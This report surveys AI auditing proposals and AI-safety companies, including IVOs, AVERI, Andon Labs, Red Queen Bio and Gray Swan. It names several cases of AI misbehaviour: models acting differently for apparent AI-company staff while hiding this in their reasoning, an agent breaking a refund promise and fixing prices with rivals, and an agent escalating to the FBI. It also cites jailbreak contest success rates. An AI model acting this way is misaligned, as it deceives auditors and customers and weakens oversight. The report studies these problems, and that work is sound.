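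Developers would choose and pay their own IVOs under both the California law and the federal bill. An IVO that often finds problems could lose customers to one that seldom does. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could switch to a more generous agency. The danger may be greater in AI because only a handful of companies are large enough to need an IVO under the federal bill, so losing one customer could ruin an IVO.

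SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for annual auditors both forbid payments that depend on the result. But an independent verification organization (IVO) would still have an incentive to favor the developer, because it would want to be hired again the next year.

Freedman replies that IVOs would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions. It could keep the license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. IVOs would therefore have a good reason to document the problems they find.

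Whether this is enough depends on how likely a lenient IVO is to be caught. If leniency brings in an extra $5 million a year and the license is worth $50 million, leniency is profitable if the yearly chance of losing the license is below 10%. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO could do poor work for years before one exposed it. Immunity from lawsuits also reduces the penalty, although few firms might take on the work without it.

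The most useful safeguard is therefore probably the bill's provision letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, since it can be used before a disaster happens. Regular use would make leniency much riskier for IVOs. The government could go further and assign IVOs to developers, but that would remove most of the competition that Fathom wants.

Verifiers can also become lenient without a financial motive if they grow close to the people they audit. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticize them. Yet Chiodo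 also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is a reason to place them inside companies. California's proposal to put IVOs inside developers' offices faces the same problem. Rotating the auditors might help, but they are already scarce.

A model could mislead even a strict auditor. Transluce reported in August that models behaved differently depending on who the user seemed to be, and gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognized the user. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt said researchers don't really know how to solve this.

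### AVERI and its assurance levels

AVERI is trying to work out what a good audit would involve. Miles Brundage co-founded it in 2025 and launched it publicly on 15 January 2026. He had spent seven years at OpenAI, where he worked on policy and advised on preparing for human-level AI, before leaving in October 2024. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the aim is to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". Auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' systems and practices with accepted standards.

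AVERI doesn't plan to carry out audits itself. Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to do that. He suggests teams that combine, for example, an auditor, a cybersecurity tester, an AI safety researcher and an academic. He also thinks auditing can start before a law requires it. Businesses could demand an audit before buying a model, insurers before covering it, and investors before putting billions of dollars into its developer.

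AVERI launched with a paper by Brundage and more than 30 other researchers that proposes four AI Assurance Levels. These describe how much confidence an audit can justify, and not how safe the model is. A dangerous model could receive a very thorough audit. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, describes the two ends of the scale:

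- **Level 1** involves some outside testing with limited access. It is similar to the evaluations that AI companies already commission.
- **Level 2** and **Level 3** are intermediate steps. Auditors receive more access at each one and make a more comprehensive assessment, as a chart in *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* shows.
- **Level 4** is "treaty grade", meaning that it gives enough assurance to support an international agreement on AI safety.

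The highest level is so demanding because countries that sign a treaty may not trust one another. A company's customer may be satisfied if an auditor tests the product on sale, but a rival government would also want to know that the company wasn't hiding a more dangerous model, which that test can't establish.

A common scale could also help with lenient verifiers. At present, two companies can both claim that outsiders have tested their models, even if one gave its testers a week with a public chatbot and the other opened its internal records. If each had to state a level, buyers and insurers could see the difference. But someone would still have to make sure auditors didn't exaggerate the level they had reached.

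California's law, Amodei's proposal and OpenAI's pilot with Transluce all came later in 2026, after AVERI's launch, and fit its support for outside checks on AI companies. There is no clear evidence that AVERI caused any of them.

### Who pays for AVERI

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, toward a goal of $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. Kahn names its funders as Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). The list appears alongside AVERI's own figures and presumably came from AVERI, so Halcyon's funding is effectively confirmed. Kahn doesn't say how much each funder gave, and nothing indicates that Halcyon helped found AVERI.

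AVERI also accepts donations from current and former employees of leading AI companies, as long as they aren't executives. Brundage called these donors "people who know where the bodies are buried". AVERI accepts free use of the companies' models but no cash from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It therefore doesn't depend on developers for its budget, though a developer could still withdraw the free use.

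AIUC, which donated to AVERI, insures AI products and writes standards for them. Brundage said AIUC gave money because it sees audits as valuable for checking whether companies meet those standards. AIUC therefore stands to gain if audits become common, and would gain more if AVERI recommended standards like AIUC's. McCormick has named AIUC as one of the companies Halcyon supports, but searches turned up no statement by AIUC confirming this.

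Fathom's rules bar corporate donations, so it wouldn't accept one from AIUC. Fathom's gift to AVERI carries less obvious risk, since Fathom sells nothing to the companies AVERI wants audited. But Fathom wants governments to adopt IVOs, and AVERI's research could strengthen its case. A legislator who hears from both should know that Fathom helps fund AVERI and that Halcyon may have funded both.

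## Companies working on AI testing, security and biosecurity

Fathom and AVERI want to change the rules that AI developers work under. Halcyon also has links to companies that sell more immediate protection, including tests of AI agents, investigations of cyberattacks and drugs against new viruses. Some of these links are better documented than others. Red Queen Bio's founders have named Halcyon as an investor, while Andon Labs' link appears only in a grant directory.

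### Andon Labs

Andon Labs tests what AI agents do when they run a business for months with nobody supervising them. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed it, gives its founding year as 2023 and lists Lukas Petersson as its active founder. The profile's web address contains the name Vectorview, so the company has probably changed its name.

Its best-known test is Vending-Bench, which Petersson and Axel Backlund introduced in February 2025. An AI agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. Each step is easy, but doing them all consistently is hard over a run that can exceed 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

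In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, while a person who tried the same test ended with about $840. But the model's runs varied widely. In one, it mistakenly assumed a delivery had arrived, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Petersson and Backlund found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone probably wouldn't prevent them.

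Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025, in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year and some suppliers try to overcharge it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at first with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Google and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

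A model can raise its score by being dishonest, so a higher score isn't necessarily good news for safety. Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. In a version with several competing agents, it arranged with its rivals to fix prices. The score alone doesn't reveal this behavior, so the test is most useful to people who read the transcripts. Even in the transcripts, the model seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so it might treat real customers differently.

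That is one reason to run real businesses as well, as Andon Labs does. Its first was a vending machine at Anthropic's office. Y Combinator's profile calls the machine "a huge hit", but Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its model had sold goods at a loss and given discounts to staff who asked for them.

The company says it aims to build a "Safe Autonomous Organization", a business that AI runs without people approving its decisions. It argues that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", presumably because a business that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson says artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, is likely enough within five years that it's worth acting as if it will happen. If he is right, researchers need to learn soon how such businesses fail. But a company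 that gets better at running businesses without people also makes it easier for others to do the same, whether or not they care about safety.

Granted AI's directory lists Andon Labs in Halcyon's portfolio but gives no amount, date or form of support, so Halcyon's role is unclear. The directory also names a company called Archia, but searches found no first-hand page for it.

### Asymmetric Security

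Asymmetric Security investigates break-ins to its customers' computer systems to find out how the attackers got in, what they took and whether they are still there. It uses AI tools it builds itself. Alexis Carlier co-founded the company. It started in 2025 and has offices in London and San Francisco, according to SecurityWeek's *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*, and its team includes former employees of the research institute RAND and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

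One of its main targets is email fraud against businesses. A criminal might get into an employee's account, wait for a large invoice to go out, and send the customer new bank details. VentureBeat's *Asymmetric Security raises funding to fight the exponential rise of AI* puts the cost of this kind of fraud at $55 billion and reports that investigators usually spend seven to ten days going through logs and email headers to find where an attack began.

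The work is slow partly because the evidence is spread across several systems. One log might show a login from an unfamiliar country, another a new rule that hides replies from the customer, and the false invoice might be in a third place. FinTech Global's *AI cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security secures $4.2m* describes how Asymmetric's software automatically collects records from email, identity and cloud systems. An investigator can then spend more time on what the records mean.

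The company also wants to use what it learns to improve AI models. It says, in a description reproduced in Founder Lodge's *Asymmetric Security*, that it turns real incidents into tests and training environments for the leading AI labs. For example, an environment might give a model the logs from a break-in and reward it for identifying the first account the attacker used. Investigators have already solved the case, so software can score the model's answer.

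This seems a fairly safe way to make models better at cybersecurity, because the ability to reconstruct a break-in mostly helps the victim, while the ability to find flaws in software can help attackers as much as defenders. A model trained this way might teach attackers which traces to erase, though they would still need to get in first. Incident records also contain customers' private emails and details of their defenses, which Asymmetric would have to remove or replace before sharing anything with a lab.

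Susa Ventures led Asymmetric's $4.2 million round in January 2026, and both SecurityWeek and FinTech Global name Halcyon Ventures among the other investors. Their reports are so similar that they probably drew on the company's announcement, in which case Asymmetric has confirmed the investment. Founder Lodge names the nonprofit, Halcyon Futures, as the investor instead, but the news reports are more likely to be right. Startup Intros also lists several individual investors, including Geoff Ralston, who helped fund AVERI too. Nothing suggests that Halcyon helped start the company.

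### Theorem

Theorem tries to prevent some of these break-ins by proving that software does what it should. Jason Gross, who worked on verified cryptography during his PhD at MIT, founded it with Rajashree Agrawal, a machine learning engineer. The company had four employees when it announced a $6 million seed round, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*.

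An ordinary test runs a program on particular inputs and checks the results. If the program adds two numbers, a tester might try 2 + 2 and 10 + 15 but could never try every pair. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. It has existed for decades but often required eight lines of proof for each line of code, so engineers reserved it for systems like aircraft and nuclear reactors. Gross's project at MIT took fifteen person-years. Theorem uses AI to write the proofs and puts the most effort into the most important parts of a program.

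One Theorem customer had a 1,500-page specification and an old program that crashed and leaked memory. Theorem's system produced 16,000 lines of new code that ran 100 times as fast, and the customer deployed it without anyone reading the code. Instead, the customer relied on a version of the specification shortened to a few hundred lines and on an automated check that the new program behaved as intended.

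People therefore have far less to read, but they have to read it more carefully. Suppose the specification for a payment program requires that it never send more money than an account holds, but omits the requirement that the money go to the right person. A program that pays strangers would still pass verification. Verification can establish that code matches a specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification is what they want. This matters more as AI writes more of the code, since people may check only a few hundred lines.

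Khosla Ventures led Theorem's funding round, and VentureBeat lists "Halcyon" among the other investors without specifying which Halcyon it means. Startup Intros' *Halcyon Venture Partners* attributes the investment to the group that works with Halcyon, the Washington accelerator. This is probably a mistake, because a portfolio list published by the accelerator includes the group's two other recent investments in the database, Occupi and TadHealth, but not Theorem.

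The same database entry seems to make another mistake by listing SAIF Partners, an unrelated investment firm, as an investor. VentureBeat names the investor as "SAIF", which is probably the Safe AI Fund that Ralston runs. The entry also dates the round to 29 January 2026, while AngelBacked's *Theorem* gives 27 January. The earlier date was a Tuesday, which matches the day VentureBeat reported.

The Halcyon that invested in Theorem is likely Halcyon Ventures. Ross Matican's biography on the MATS website says that his work at Halcyon includes investments in the verification of advanced AI. But neither Theorem nor Halcyon appears to have said publicly which Halcyon invested, so the link still needs confirmation.

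### Red Queen Bio

Red Queen Bio develops drugs against viruses, including ones that people might one day design with AI. Its founders, Hannu Rajaniemi and Nikolai Eroshenko, had been building the biotechnology company HelixNano since 2016. While HelixNano was working with OpenAI, they saw AI models invent new laboratory methods. They concluded that models able to design better drugs could also design more dangerous viruses, and in 2025 they spun Red Queen Bio out of HelixNano to work on defenses. Eroshenko is its chief executive and Rajaniemi is its executive director.

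Red Queen Bio calls its plan "defensive co-scaling". AI improves quickly because companies spend huge and growing sums on it, while government budgets for biological defense stay fairly flat. The company therefore wants to tie biological defense to the same models and money. It works with AI developers to identify what their models could help an attacker do, and tries to prepare treatments in advance. Each new model should also improve the company's drug design, so that defenders benefit from the progress that creates the threat.

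The technical half of this plan is more plausible than the financial half. Rajaniemi has said that the company is borrowing ideas from catastrophe insurance and that investors in AI won't accept an uninsured risk as large as COVID. But a pandemic would harm everyone, and any one AI company would bear only a small part of that harm, so each could leave the others to pay for a defense that protects them all. Governments could solve this by requiring companies to pay, and Red Queen Bio has been talking to policymakers about incentives, but it started without a settled way to make money.

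A study with OpenAI gave early support to the founders' view of what models can do. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* explains that Red Queen Bio helped build a way to test how a model proposes and improves real experiments. GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard method of molecular cloning, which copies a chosen piece of DNA inside living cells. Scientists tried the changes and gave the model the results, and it then proposed more. After several rounds, the method was 79 times as efficient, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025).

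The result is less important in practice than the number makes it sound. OpenAI had chosen a simple experimental system, people did all the physical work, and saving effort in one step doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. Still, the study showed that a model could learn from laboratory results and contribute something new. That ability is useful to drug companies, but the founders fear that attackers could use it too.

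Red Queen Bio's first products are antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it from infecting cells. AI models design the antibodies, and the company makes and tests them in its laboratory, then feeds the results back into the models to improve the next designs. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses and plans its first clinical trials in 2027. It hopes to cover coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox later. In January 2026, it began an antibody partnership with AbTherx, which supplies technology to drug developers (AbTherx, 2026).

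Eroshenko's main technical bet is on antibodies that attach very tightly, because patients would then need less of them. If a dose fell from 500 milligrams to 50, the same factory output could treat ten times as many people. That could help a lot in a pandemic, when there is no time to build new factories. But viruses change, and the Omicron variant of the COVID virus escaped most of the antibody drugs doctors had been using. An attacker could also choose a virus that existing antibodies don't fit. Red Queen Bio's success would then depend on how fast it could design and test a new antibody, and a better AI model can't easily speed up clinical trials.

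When Red Queen Bio launched, some critics worried that its own research could be dangerous. They asked whether it would do gain-of-function work, which gives a virus new abilities such as spreading more easily, and complained that the founders hadn't answered clearly. Others replied that defending against AI-designed viruses is valuable enough to justify some risk. The company now says it never does dangerous gain-of-function research and never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens. The commitment on pathogens is clear, but the company still decides which other experiments count as "dangerous", and outside review would be more reassuring.

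OpenAI led Red Queen Bio's $15 million seed round in November 2025. TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity* reports that the founders themselves named Halcyon Futures as an investor, along with Cerberus Ventures and Fifty Years, so the tie is confirmed. Goodwin (2025), from the law firm that advised on the deal, describes the round as part of the company's separation from HelixNano. Halcyon therefore invested at the start, although the founders had already worked together for nine years and there is no sign that Halcyon introduced them or gave them the idea. The company had raised $36 million in total by September 2026, but it isn't clear whether Halcyon contributed to the $21 million raised after the seed round.

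It is also odd that the founders named the nonprofit rather than the fund. Nonprofits can buy shares, so Halcyon Futures may have made the investment itself. Or the founders may have used the better-known name for money that came from Halcyon Ventures. If Red Queen Bio succeeds, the source of the money will determine whether the profit goes to charitable work or to the fund's investors.

OpenAI has a more obvious conflict of interest. It owns part of Red Queen Bio, which studies the dangers of OpenAI's models, and a finding that one of them was unsafe could hurt OpenAI's business. Some OpenAI executives also had personal interests to declare, including one with a stake that OpenAI valued at less than $2,500. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, those executives took no part in approving the investment, and OpenAI's chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict reviewed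 it. These steps address the executives' conflicts but not OpenAI's own. Red Queen Bio is a public benefit corporation and says its governance puts the mission ahead of any one partner, but that claim would be easier to trust if the company took money from several rival AI developers.

### Five more companies on McCormick's list

The ties to the five other companies in McCormick's career history are only claimed, and it isn't clear which of the companies Halcyon Ventures invested in. All five seem to have started after McCormick stopped being a partner at GPV, so the ties are unlikely to date from his main years there.

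**Gray Swan** looks for weaknesses in AI systems before attackers find them. Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University founded it. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In a public contest in spring 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts, about 3%, succeeded. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time.

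**Haize Labs**, which Leonard Tang founded with Richard Liu and Steve Li, does similar work with more automation. Its software searches for inputs that make a customer's AI product fail. In early 2025 it released Verdict, a free tool that combines several AI judgments into one, for example by having a second model check the first model's grade.

**Softmax** does more basic research on alignment. Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin launched it in March 2025. Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023. The founders think that controlling AI from above will eventually fail, and they study how simulated agents learn to cooperate, somewhat as cells do in a body. The comparison fits people and AI systems less well, because they lack the common interest that cells in a body have from sharing nearly all their genes.

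**Lucid Computing**, led by Kristian Rönn, works on verifying the location of AI chips, which could help governments enforce export limits. One general method is to time a chip's replies to a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. In May 2025, US senators proposed a law that would require location checks on exported chips, which would give companies like Lucid a market.

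**Musubi** helps online platforms detect fraud, spam and abusive content. Tom Quisel, former chief technology officer of the dating site OkCupid, co-founded the company, which announced $5 million in seed funding in 2025. Its work is less related to advanced AI than that of the other companies in this section, although AI has made convincing fake accounts much cheaper to create.
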